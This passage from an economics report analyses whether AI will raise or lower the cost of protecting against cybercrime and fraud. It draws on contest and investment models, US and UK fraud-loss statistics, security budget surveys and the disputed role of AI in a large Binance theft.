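| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% |
| 1 | 200% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% |

The $250 billion saving corresponds to the top row, the most favourable case for a lower overhead. Elasticity probably differs between buyers. Cheaper screening mostly saves money for a bank that already screens every payment, but a clinic that has never been able to afford a security service may buy its first one when the price falls.

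In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of using AI to reach a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later.

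These figures are only a rough guide to the price of security work, because the tests cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman and Bye call such tests an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites price falls of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

Protection as a whole will get cheaper much more slowly than AI, because it also includes guards, card readers and customers' time. If AI can take over work that makes up a fifth of the cost of protection, and the cost of that work falls 13-fold, the total cost falls by 18%. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending would fall by about 10%, and with an elasticity of 1.5, it would rise by about 11%.

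Spending on AI has grown as its price has fallen. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But AI also became much more capable over that period, so the increase doesn't show what buyers would do if only the price changed.

Elasticity also leaves out the attackers. Cheaper AI lowers their costs too, and they may respond to better defences by attacking more or by giving up.

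### A contest between attackers and defenders

A simple contest model takes attackers into account. The economist Gordon Tullock used this kind of model to study lobbying, and Jack Hirshleifer used it to study conflict. The version here is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data.

Attackers spend *a* trying to take some exposed value *V*, and defenders spend *d* protecting it. Relative attack efficiency, *k*, is what a dollar of attack achieves compared with a dollar of defence. If *k* is 0.1, attackers need $10 to match $1 of defence. The outcome depends on how the two sides' efforts compare:

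**share of exposed value lost = ka ÷ (ka + d)**

Each side chooses its spending to do as well as it can, given what the other side spends:

1. Attackers earn the stolen value minus *a*. Another dollar of attack brings in Vkd ÷ (ka + d)², and they keep spending until this equals $1.
2. Defenders lose the stolen value plus *d*. Another dollar of defence saves Vka ÷ (ka + d)², and they also stop when this equals $1.
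3. Both expressions equal 1, which is possible only if *a* equals *d*. Putting *a* in place of *d* gives the result.

**a = d = Vk ÷ (1 + k)²**

**share lost = k ÷ (1 + k)**

If the exposed value is $100, the results are:

| Relative attack efficiency (k) | Spending on defence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $4.5 | $4.8 |
| 0.1 | $8.3 | $9.1 |
| 0.2 | $13.9 | $16.7 |
| 1 | $25.0 | $50.0 |
| 5 | $13.9 | $83.3 |

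At *k* = 0.1, a defender who spent $1 less would lose another $1.12 to theft, and one who spent $1 more would save only 90 cents. The $8.3 spent on defence is security overhead. The $9.1 stolen is a transfer, and the $8.3 the attackers spend is a resource cost that the overhead doesn't include.

If AI makes both attackers and defenders ten times as productive, *k* doesn't change, so spending and losses don't change either. Scammers send ten times as many messages and banks run ten times as many checks, for the same money.

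If AI doubles what each dollar of defence achieves and doesn't help attackers, *k* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and spending on defence falls by 45%. If it instead doubles what attackers achieve with a dollar, *k* rises to 0.2 and spending on defence rises by 68%. In this model, whether AI raises or lowers the overhead depends on which side gains more. There is good evidence that AI helps both sides, including its success at persuading donors and finding flaws in software, but nobody has measured the two gains on a common scale.

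Spending peaks when the sides are evenly matched, at *k* = 1. As *k* rises above 1, protection achieves so little that defenders buy less of it and accept larger losses. At *k* = 5 they spend $13.9, the same as at *k* = 0.2, but lose five times as much. So a falling overhead is good news only if losses are also falling.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a similar pattern in a model of two states that choose how many weapons to buy. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large.

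In the contest formula, the elasticity of demand for protection is twice the share of exposed value lost. At *k* = 0.1 that is 0.18, so cheaper protection reduces spending considerably. A lower price raises spending only if attackers are already taking more than half of the exposed value. British banks estimate that they stopped about two-thirds of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2024, so cheaper screening should lower their spending if the model is roughly right.

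### When attackers give up

In the contest, both sides choose at the same time. In practice, attackers can often see how well a target is protected before they decide whether to attack. At *k* = 0.1, a defender who visibly spends $10 makes even the first dollar of attack unprofitable, because it would bring in only 99 cents. Attackers stay away, and the defender's total cost is $10 instead of $17.4. The amount needed to keep them away is proportional to *k*, so halving the price of protection halves spending on it.

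*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies a more detailed version for companies that protect AI systems. A defender and an attacker race to find a flaw. The defender first decides how much testing to buy, and the attacker decides how hard to search after seeing that choice. If the attacker wins the race, the defender loses money until it repairs the flaw.

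The table applies the paper's formula to its illustrative settings, with the speed of repair fixed. The defender starts with one free unit of testing.

| Price of a unit of testing | Units used | Extra spending | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |

While attacks continue, halving the price of testing makes the defender want four times as much of it, so spending rises. Once the defender buys four units, the attacker gives up. The defender then has no reason to buy more, so spending falls if the price drops further.

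Complete deterrence is harder to achieve in practice than in a model, because some attackers are governments that don't need to make a profit, and others can't tell how well a target is protected. Still, spending on protection could plausibly rise for several years as AI gets cheaper and then fall. A researcher who saw only the rise could wrongly conclude that cheaper protection always raises total spending.

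Majumdar and Chavan also let the defender pay for faster repairs. In one of their examples, attacks become so cheap that the defender spends all its extra money on repair rather than testing. Its total cost is 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender that can pay only for testing. If AI makes attacks much cheaper, response costs may therefore make up more of the overhead and defence costs less.

### How much one company should spend

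The best-known result on security spending comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). The paper models one company protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. The company knows how likely an attack is, how likely the attack is to succeed and how much a successful attack would cost. Each extra dollar of security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the previous dollar did. For two broad types of relationship between spending and risk, the company should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its expected loss, and the best amount is usually much lower.

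Suppose a company expects to lose $400,000 if it buys no extra protection, and spending $100,000 would halve that loss. In the simpler of the two types, $100,000 is also the best amount to spend, or 25% of the expected loss. The same formula shows what happens if the price of protection changes:

| Price of protection | Best amount to spend | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as high | $0 | $400,000 |
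| Twice as high | $82,800 | $282,800 |
| As in the example | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Half as high | $91,400 | $141,400 |
| A quarter as high | $75,000 | $100,000 |

As in the contest model, spending is highest when protection prevents half of the possible loss. The two models use the same formula if attackers' spending is fixed.

The 37% limit is a share of what a company would lose without extra protection. Companies can observe only what they lose with that protection, and people who quote the limit sometimes apply it to this smaller number. In the example, a company that spent 37% of the $200,000 it still loses would spend $74,000, which is too little.

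The limit also doesn't hold for every relationship between spending and risk. Gordon and Loeb left that question open, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the limit can fail. When enough spending can remove a threat completely, the best amount to spend can be close to 50% of the expected loss under the original conditions, and close to 100% if one technical condition is relaxed.

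Gordon and Loeb found that a company shouldn't always spend most on its most vulnerable information. In their second model of how spending reduces the chance of a successful attack, a company facing a possible loss of $400,000 should spend nothing if that chance is already below about 10%, because the information is fairly safe, or if it is above about 70%, because protection would cost too much for what it achieves. If AI made some information that easy to steal, companies might stop protecting it, and their security spending would fall while their losses rose.

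Their model treats the threat as fixed, ignores catastrophic losses and assumes that the company weighs risks purely by their average cost. The first assumption fits AI worst. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, lets attackers respond to a company's defences and finds that this raises the best amount to spend. In his model, attackers use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to learn how to evade existing defences. The more defences a company has installed, the more attackers gain from learning to evade them, at least up to a point.

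### When one company's defence affects others

A company that weighs only its own losses may spend more or less on security than is best for society. Suppose a gang plans to steal $100 from one of two similar shops, so each shop expects to lose $50. One shop spends $10 on an alarm, and the gang chooses the other. The second shop then buys the same alarm, and each again expects to lose $50. The shops have spent $20 between them, and the gang still steals $100.

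If much of the protection that AI makes cheaper works by sending attackers elsewhere, the overhead could grow without any fall in crime. When the price falls, each company would also increase its protection by more than is best for the economy as a whole, because part of its benefit comes from attackers moving to other targets.

Other kinds of protection help people who didn't pay for them. The two shops could pay $30 for a shared list of stolen cards that saves each of them $20. Together they would gain $10, but neither would buy the list alone. A company that keeps hackers out of its network also protects its customers and suppliers, because hackers often use one company's systems to reach another's. Companies tend to spend too little on this kind of protection.

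Bono thinks companies spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information about attacks. He argues this from general economic principles, not from his model.

His model does show how much sharing information can matter within one company. Suppose a company divides a fixed capacity to detect attacks among ten systems, such as email, laptops and online storage. If the systems share no information, attackers have ten times the advantage they would have against a single system. If each system can use half of what the others detect, the advantage is only 1.8 times as large, and with full sharing it is the same as against a single system. Software that compares warnings from many systems could therefore protect a large company better than ten separate products, possibly at lower cost.

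### What happens when both sides do more

In the contest, an equal gain for both sides changes nothing, because only the ratio of their efforts matters. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that total effort often matters too. More effort on both sides may first favour attackers and later defenders.

They give the example of software flaws that nobody has found yet. Suppose a program has ten, and attackers and defenders search separately and find the same number. Defenders repair whatever they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed:

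| Flaws found by each side | Flaws that only attackers know about, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both gives attackers more to use. Once defenders have found most of the flaws, few are left for attackers. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated searching to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

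They also noted that attackers' and defenders' automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner. For example, Calif and Wiz both found the first of the two PHP flaws with AI.

The model assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, but in practice repair is slow. Open-source maintainers had repaired only 14% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. If both sides found all ten flaws and defenders had repaired the same share, attackers could still use 8.6 on average.

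The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Majumdar and Chavan show why this matters for AI systems, whose users can type almost anything. Defenders who keep finding attacks and never lose an earlier repair eventually block them all if the number of possible attacks is limited, but some attack always remains if that number keeps growing.

Defenders can block every attack much sooner if each repair blocks a whole family of similar attacks. Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives the average time this takes when defenders discover one attack at random in each round, possibly one they have seen before. With 100 attacks, it takes about 519 rounds if each attack needs its own repair, but about 29 if the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair blocks a whole family.

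Scams may not follow the same path as software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in missile defence, doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through, because each interceptor has some chance of missing. Scam messages may scale the same way. If scammers send ten times as many and banks' filters stay equally accurate, ten times as many will reach customers. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, for future work.

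Software could therefore become far safer while the cost of dealing with scams continued to rise.

The arguments for a higher and a lower overhead could both be right, at different times. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually improve defence, but more slowly than it improves attack. In the contest, if *k* rose from 0.1 to 0.2 for some years and later fell to 0.05, spending on defence would rise from $8.3 to $13.9 and then fall to $4.5.

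### Assumptions that fail in practice

The contest model is based on the assumption that defenders lose exactly what attackers gain, so defenders in it always spend less than thieves take from them. But the middle estimate of actual spending on online protection is $784 billion a year, almost three times the direct losses of about $275 billion included in the $500 billion estimate of cybercrime costs.

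The model fits better if a theft harms the defender more than it benefits the thief. Suppose defenders lose $3 for every $1 that attackers take, because they also pay for repairs and lose business. With *k* at 0.1 and $100 for attackers to take, defenders spend $9.4 and attackers steal $3.2, a ratio of about three to one. The real multiple may not be three, because both estimates are rough and some protection, such as bank compliance, has other purposes. If it is, spending would keep rising until *k* reached 3 instead of 1, leaving more room for AI to push the overhead up.

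Defenders in real economies also have very different resources. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organisations slow to adopt new technology, points out that security spending is uneven. Suppose half of the $100 belongs to large companies, for which AI halves *k* from 0.1 to 0.05, and the other half belongs to small companies, for which *k* doubles to 0.2. Total spending on defence rises from $8.3 to $9.2, because the small companies' extra spending exceeds the large companies' savings, and losses rise from $9.1 to $10.7.

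Exposed value, *V*, will probably change as well. Spending is proportional to *V* in the formula, so giving AI agents access to bank accounts, email and company records raises the overhead even if attackers don't improve. If exposed value doubled while defence became twice as effective, spending would rise from $8.3 to $9.1. Nobody has a good estimate of exposed value today, so nobody can work out *k* from data on losses.

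The models also assume that defenders know what they lose and can adjust their spending freely. But many companies don't know what an attack cost them, and some spending is required. Banks, for example, run far more compliance checks than they would choose to. If AI makes those checks cheaper, spending on them may fall, or it may stay the same if regulators respond by asking for more. In the second case, the elasticity depends more on the regulators' choices than on the banks'.

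## What spending and loss data show so far

AI can raise or lower security overhead, depending on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Yearly figures on losses and budgets might show which side it has helped more. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so there are three full years of data since criminals gained easy access to such tools. Americans reported much larger losses in those years, but the growth began earlier and was faster before 2023. British fraud losses barely changed relative to the economy, and surveys put the growth of companies' security budgets anywhere from 5% to 12% a year. AI may have affected all of these figures, but none of them clearly shows an effect.

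### Losses that Americans report

Two US agencies publish yearly totals. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the newest figures from its complaint centre. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, collects reports of all kinds of fraud. Its totals come from *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress.

| Year | Reported to the FBI | Share of US GDP | Reported to the FTC | Share of US GDP |
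|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 0.020% | about $3 billion | 0.014% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 0.029% | over $6 billion | 0.025% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 0.040% | nearly $9 billion | 0.035% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 0.045% | over $10 billion | 0.036% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 0.057% | $12.5 billion | 0.043% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 0.068% | $15.9 billion | 0.052% |

The shares are based on an assumed US GDP of about $21.4 trillion in 2020 and $30.6 trillion in 2025. The two columns of losses overlap because the FBI passes its complaints to the FTC, so adding them would count some losses twice.

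Both totals more than tripled as a share of GDP in five years, but much of the growth came before ChatGPT. Losses reported to the FBI grew 57% a year between 2020 and 2022 and 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The annual increase in dollars changed little, from about $3 billion before 2023 to $3.5 billion since. The pandemic moved much of life online in 2020 and 2021, so growth in those years was probably unusually fast. Without AI, growth might have slowed even more after 2022.

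The breakdown by type of crime is also inconclusive. AI should help criminals with business email compromise, in which they pose as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment, because the crime depends on convincing writing. Yet reported losses were $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025, a slight fall relative to GDP. Losses to people posing as government officials were about $400 million in both 2023 and 2024, then doubled to $798 million in 2025.

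Investment scams account for about half of the growth in reported losses since 2023. Reported losses to these scams rose from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion, mostly through fake cryptocurrency investments. AI could have contributed by writing messages to victims, but the spread of cryptocurrency and the growth of scam compounds in Southeast Asia could have contributed too.

### More crime or more reporting?

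The FBI's total rises when criminals steal more or when more victims report their losses. It rose 26% from 2024 to 2025, and would have risen by the same amount without any increase in crime if victims had reported 10% of their losses in 2024 and 12.6% in 2025.

| Year | Complaints to the FBI | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 792,000 | $5,300 |
| 2023 | 880,000 | $14,200 |
| 2024 | 860,000 | $19,300 |
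| 2025 | 1,009,000 | $20,700 |

These averages include complaints that involved no loss, but Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) presents the 2024 figure as the average loss per victim.

In 2024 the number of complaints fell, so losses grew only because the average loss per complaint rose. In 2025 complaints rose by 17% and the average loss by 7%. More reporting could therefore explain much of the growth in losses in 2025, but not in 2024.

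Some of the figures almost certainly reflect changes in reporting or record-keeping. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while total phishing complaints fell from about 299,000 to 192,000. Criminals are unlikely to have sent older people 17 times as many phishing messages while sending fewer to everyone else.

The FTC's data have similar problems. The agency's database gained 70 data sources in 2025, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), and the number of fraud reports rose from 2.6 million to 3 million. In 2024, the number of reports was flat, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, according to the FTC (2025). About 40% more people therefore reported a loss, while total losses rose by 25%, so the average loss fell by about a tenth.

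Over the longer period, though, the FTC attributes the growth mainly to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. People who lost that much in 2020 already had a strong reason to report it, so at least part of the increase is probably real.

Victims can also take a long time to discover a crime. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were sending money to fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78% of them didn't know it was a scam. Some losses reported in 2025 may therefore have happened earlier, and many losses from 2025 won't appear in the figures until later.

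Estimates that correct for unreported crime don't help to measure growth. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true loss in 2025 at $148.2 billion, up 25.8% from 2024. That is about seven times the FBI's total, which also rose by 25.8%. The two growth rates match because the corrected estimate takes its growth entirely from complaints to the FBI.

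Estimates of fraud losses also depend on the assumed reporting rate. The FTC cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Allowing for unreported cases, the FTC estimates that fraud cost American consumers up to $195.9 billion in 2024. If the share who complain rose to 5.8% and the FTC kept using 4.8%, its estimate would grow by about a fifth even if fraud didn't.

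### Fraud at British banks

British figures depend less on victims' willingness to contact the authorities, because banks, card issuers and payment companies supply the data (UK Finance, 2026). "Unauthorised" fraud means payments the customer didn't make, such as purchases with a stolen card number. In "authorised" fraud, a criminal tricks the customer into making the payment.

| £ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
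|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised losses | 709 | 722 | 703 |
| Authorised losses | 460 | 451 | 576 |
| **Total losses** | **1,169** | **1,173** | **1,279** |
| Share of UK GDP | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Unauthorised fraud stopped | 1,250 | 1,450 | 1,680 |
| Share of unauthorised attempts stopped | 64% | 67% | 70% |

The table uses the figures as first published. Payment Expert (2026) reports that unauthorised losses fell by 5% in 2025 and authorised losses rose by 19%, which implies that UK Finance had revised the 2024 total up to about £1.22 billion. On the revised figures, total losses rose by 4% to 5%, roughly as fast as the economy grew.

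Criminals attempted about 10% more unauthorised fraud by value in 2025, and banks stopped a larger share of it. This is what we would expect if both sides were improving and defenders were slightly ahead. The figures don't include what banks spent to stop the fraud.

Losses from authorised fraud, where AI's persuasiveness could show up first, rose 19%. Some of that rise may be extra reporting, because the refund rules changed at about the same time. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. Customers who can get their money back have a stronger reason to report fraud.

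Fraud with lost or stolen cards is a useful comparison because AI does little to help people commit it. Losses from such fraud fell slightly, from £111.7 million to £109.8 million, according to *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* by FICO, which sells fraud-detection software. The contrast with authorised fraud is consistent with AI helping scammers, but the refund rules would produce the same contrast.

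Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) covers payments that customers make from their bank accounts through other companies' apps. Firms that work with these payments told Open Banking Limited that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different, and that tricking the customer was still the main method.

### Card fraud per £100 spent

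Card fraud is better measured against card spending than against GDP. British losses had fallen to 8.4p per £100 spent by 2018, after the switch to chip cards.

The 2018 rate implies that people spent about £800 billion on British cards that year. If card spending has since grown only as fast as the economy, by roughly 40%, it reached about £1.1 trillion in 2025. The £703 million of unauthorised losses would then be about 6.3p per £100. The rate for cards alone must be lower, because the unauthorised losses in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) also include cheque fraud and break-ins to online bank accounts.

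This is a rough upper estimate, but it suggests that the rate of card fraud has continued to fall since 2018. If AI has made card criminals more productive, banks have more than offset the gain so far.

### What companies spend on security

Budgets are more direct evidence than losses of whether security overhead is rising, because losses are not part of that overhead. Two surveys published within weeks of each other in 2026 had very different results.

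The research firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search found that security budgets rose by 5%, after a 4% rise the year before (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*). About seven in ten security chiefs named AI as their top priority for new spending. The main uses were automating the work of security teams and controlling who has access to company systems.

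Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and GLG, a company that connects clients with industry experts, surveyed 302 security chiefs in March. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) puts budget growth at about 12%. Gartner forecasts a similar rise, 13.6%, in worldwide security spending in 2026.

If GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, security budgets that also grow by 5% a year stay the same share of the economy. If budgets grow by 12% a year instead, their share doubles in about 11 years.

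Part of the gap probably comes from the questions. BCG asked security chiefs how their company's spending had changed and how it would change. A figure given in March for the current year is mostly a plan, which the company can later cut. "Spending" may also include money outside the security chief's own budget, such as protection that the IT department buys with its cloud services.

A survey that includes many small companies with fast-growing security budgets can also report high average growth even if total spending rises slowly. According to IANS, security budgets range from about $1 million at companies with up to $100 million in revenue to more than $30 million at those with over $10 billion. If a small company raises its budget from $1 million to $1.2 million and a large one goes from $30 million to $31 million, the average of their growth rates is about 12%, but their combined spending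 rises by only about 4%.

BCG sells advice on security, and IANS sells research and advice to security teams, so neither survey comes from a neutral source. The lower figure is probably a better guide to what established companies have budgeted, while the higher one may better reflect what they expect to spend.

Both surveys suggest that AI is changing what companies buy more clearly than how much they spend. In the IANS survey, AI led new spending in a year when total budgets barely outgrew the previous year's increase. BCG asked what effect companies' own adoption of AI would have on security spending over the next three to five years:

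| Expected effect on security spending | Share of security chiefs |
|---|---|
| Higher for one or two years, then normal growth | 49% |
| Money moves between categories, with little change in the total | 18% |
| Growth keeps accelerating | 15% |
| Automation slows growth | 9% |
| Too early to say | 6% |
| A large reduction | 3% |

Almost two-thirds of BCG's respondents expect AI to increase spending, at least for a while, and only 3% expect large savings. But these are forecasts by people whose budgets are at stake. BCG also reports that 89% of organisations had experienced AI-enabled attacks and 35% had suffered a significant impact. The attack figures are hard to interpret because many organisations couldn't recognise an AI-powered phishing attack on their own systems.

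### Losses that officials and forecasters attribute to AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its 2025 report. It recorded 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats the $893 million as a minimum, because victims often don't know that a scammer used AI. The FBI makes the same point about investment scams, where AI-related complaints account for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost.

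But the figure could also overstate losses from criminals' use of AI, because the FBI's label covers any complaint that refers to AI. A complaint about a website offering a fictitious AI trading robot may qualify even if the criminals didn't use AI themselves. Investment scams make up 71% of the AI-related losses, so such cases could matter. The FTC has taken several companies to court for exaggerating what their AI products could do or earn, which shows that sellers do use claims about AI to attract customers.

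AI-related complaints also involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly double the overall average. About two-thirds of that gap arises because investment scams, which cost victims far more than other crimes, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment scams, the average loss was $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $119,000 overall.

The damage AI does through crime is the extra loss it causes, and estimating that requires a guess about what would have happened without AI. Even a perfect count of crimes that involved AI wouldn't measure it, because many of the victims would have lost money to scammers anyway.

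The Consumer Federation of America scales the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses up to $6.3 billion and describes this as "another" loss on top of its $148.2 billion estimate. That counts the money twice, because the FBI's main total already includes the AI-related complaints.

In 2024, Deloitte's financial services researchers predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, could help push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the FBI's total for that year, so the FBI's later totals are a reasonable test of the forecast.

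Deloitte's projection of $40 billion in fraud losses by 2027 requires growth of about 34% a year. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, so they would have to grow by 38% a year for two more years to reach that total. That is possible, but the $40 billion covers all fraud, and some people mistakenly quote it as a forecast of losses to AI fraud alone. Reaching it would also be weak evidence that AI was the cause, because losses grew faster than 34% a year between 2020 and 2022, before criminals had generative AI tools.

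### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (The Record, 2026). The amount is about 30% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and more than four times the $1.5 billion that the FBI says North Korea stole from another exchange, Bybit, in early 2025.

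According to a November report in Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the hackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. If that account is right, the theft was AI-related by the FBI's definition. Adding $6.3 billion to the $893 million in the 2025 report would make the AI-related total about eight times as large.

Ori Segal, a security executive, disagreed with that reading in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He pointed out that the AI tool belonged to Binance. In his view, the tool was the only new element of the hack, and the other steps didn't need AI.

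How much of the $6.3 billion to attribute to AI therefore depends on the counting method. Counting every crime in which AI played a part would attribute all of it to AI, while counting only what AI added to the hackers' abilities might attribute none. A third method is to ask whether the theft would have failed if Binance had not used the tool, which depends on whether the hackers had another way in.

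If AI made the hackers more capable, developers could restrict what their models will help with. If the weak point was an AI tool with access to Binance's systems, companies need to guard their own AI tools more carefully, which adds to security overhead even if attackers never use AI. Segal's account supports the second remedy.

### Why the totals can't show an effect

Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the yearly cost of cybercrime. A 20% rise would shift that range to $120 billion to $1.2 trillion, which would mostly overlap with the original.

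A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high still shows whether someone is gaining weight. Similarly, even when estimates range widely, researchers could detect a rise without knowing the true level if they repeated the same calculation every year and its errors stayed the same.

However, the errors change over time. The estimate for individuals more than doubles if researchers replace the 2019 figure for the share of cybercrime its survey covered with the 2024 figure. That increase is far larger than the change they want to detect.

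Chance variation also makes changes in fraud hard to detect. The 10,000-person survey behind that estimate found only about 108 victims of bank or card fraud, so two surveys of that size could easily differ by a quarter in the number of victims even if the fraud rate had not changed. To detect a 20% rise reliably, researchers would need to survey about 40,000 people each year. They would need even more to detect a change in the amount lost, because a few very large losses dominate the average.

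Damage can also take years to appear. Lukosiute and colleagues give the example of Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that stayed undetected inside some American networks for up to five years. If AI helped hackers break into more networks in 2026, the costs might not show up in the data until after 2030.

Even an undisputed rise in cybercrime losses could reflect economic growth. If losses kept pace with an economy growing by 5% a year, they would rise by more than 20% in four years. AI may also be changing attack and defence at once. If scammers made 25% more attempts and banks cut the success rate by a fifth, total losses would not change and would not show either effect.

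### Tracking particular crimes instead

Lukosiute and colleagues propose setting the total aside and looking for AI's influence in specific crimes. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of attacks that covers the main types of cybercrime, and weight each by its share of the damage.
2. For each type, pick signs that could show criminals adopting AI or gaining from it.
3. Appoint a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists to review the evidence regularly and judge whether AI has raised the damage past a set level, such as 20% for one type of crime.

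Suppose investment scams cause 50% of the damage in the set, business email compromise 30% and ransomware 20%. If the panel judges that AI has raised the damage from these crimes by 30%, 10% and 0% respectively, the overall increase is 18%, of which investment scams account for 15 percentage points.

The weights would need to be chosen carefully, because ransomware would count for very little if the panel took them from complaints to the FBI. The FBI's figure of $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025 leaves out lost business, staff time and repair costs, and some victims report no amount.

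Each of the signs that Lukosiute and colleagues suggest could also mislead:

| Sign | What it could reveal | What could mislead the panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code in malicious software | Criminals use AI to build attacks | Honest programmers use it too, and the attack may do no extra damage |
| Discussion on criminal forums | Which tools criminals find useful | Sellers exaggerate, and skilled groups may stay silent |
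| Jobs in scam operations | Software is replacing staff | Police raids also reduce staff |
| More sophisticated attacks in security companies' records | Attackers are becoming more capable | The companies may be getting better at noticing |
| Regular tests of AI models on the steps of an attack | What criminals could do with AI | Criminals may not do it |

Changes in staffing look like the most informative sign. In the scam compound division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff did scripted work that AI could take over. If compounds cut those jobs while payments into their cryptocurrency accounts held steady, AI would be the most likely explanation. Researchers could track the payments through public cryptocurrency records but would have to rely on escaped workers for information about staffing.

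The panel would still be making judgements, and its members could share the same mistaken assumptions. As a safeguard, they could publish forecasts of figures that others can check, such as next year's authorised fraud losses in Britain. A panel with a poor record on those forecasts would deserve less trust on questions that nobody can check.

Some thresholds are also too low for this method. Lukosiute and colleagues note that California's AI safety law and at least one AI company use a threshold of $1 billion in damage. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, that is a rise of 0.2%, which no panel could distinguish from ordinary variation. Evidence at that scale has to come from investigating individual incidents. People still disagree about what AI contributed to the Binance theft, which was six times as large.

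## How large the overhead would have to be to destabilise an economy

The yearly totals don't show what AI has done to the overhead so far, but governments may care more about how far it could rise before it did serious damage. That depends on what "destabilise" means. Researchers could test for at least three outcomes:

- Protection takes so many resources, or so much trust, that living standards rise more slowly.
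- People or companies abandon an activity, such as paying online, because staying safe costs more than the activity is worth.
- One attack stops something the whole country relies on, such as the electricity grid.

The overhead's share of GDP is a natural measure of slower growth in living standards, but not of other kinds of instability. People could stop shopping online, or a power grid could fail, while the overhead was still 1% of GDP.

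### What a higher share would cost in growth

Moving resources into protection causes a one-time loss in the output left for everything else. If security overhead rose from today's middle estimate of 1.35% of GDP to 4% over ten years, the output left for other uses would grow about 0.27 percentage points a year more slowly during that decade, then return to its normal growth rate. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, the total loss would equal a little over one year's growth. Growth would slow permanently only if protection, or the crime behind it, also discouraged investment or new ideas.

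Latin America is a useful comparison because crime there is unusually costly. *The Costs of Crime and Violence* (2024), by researchers at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), estimates the direct cost at 3.4% of GDP across 22 countries in 2022. That equals 78% of public education budgets, according to the IDB's *High Crime Costs Burden Latin America and the Caribbean*.

The 3.4% isn't all protection, because it includes the lost human capital of murder victims. Oxford Analytica's *Latin America violence carries economic cost* gives part of the breakdown from an earlier IDB study, which put the total at 3.55%:

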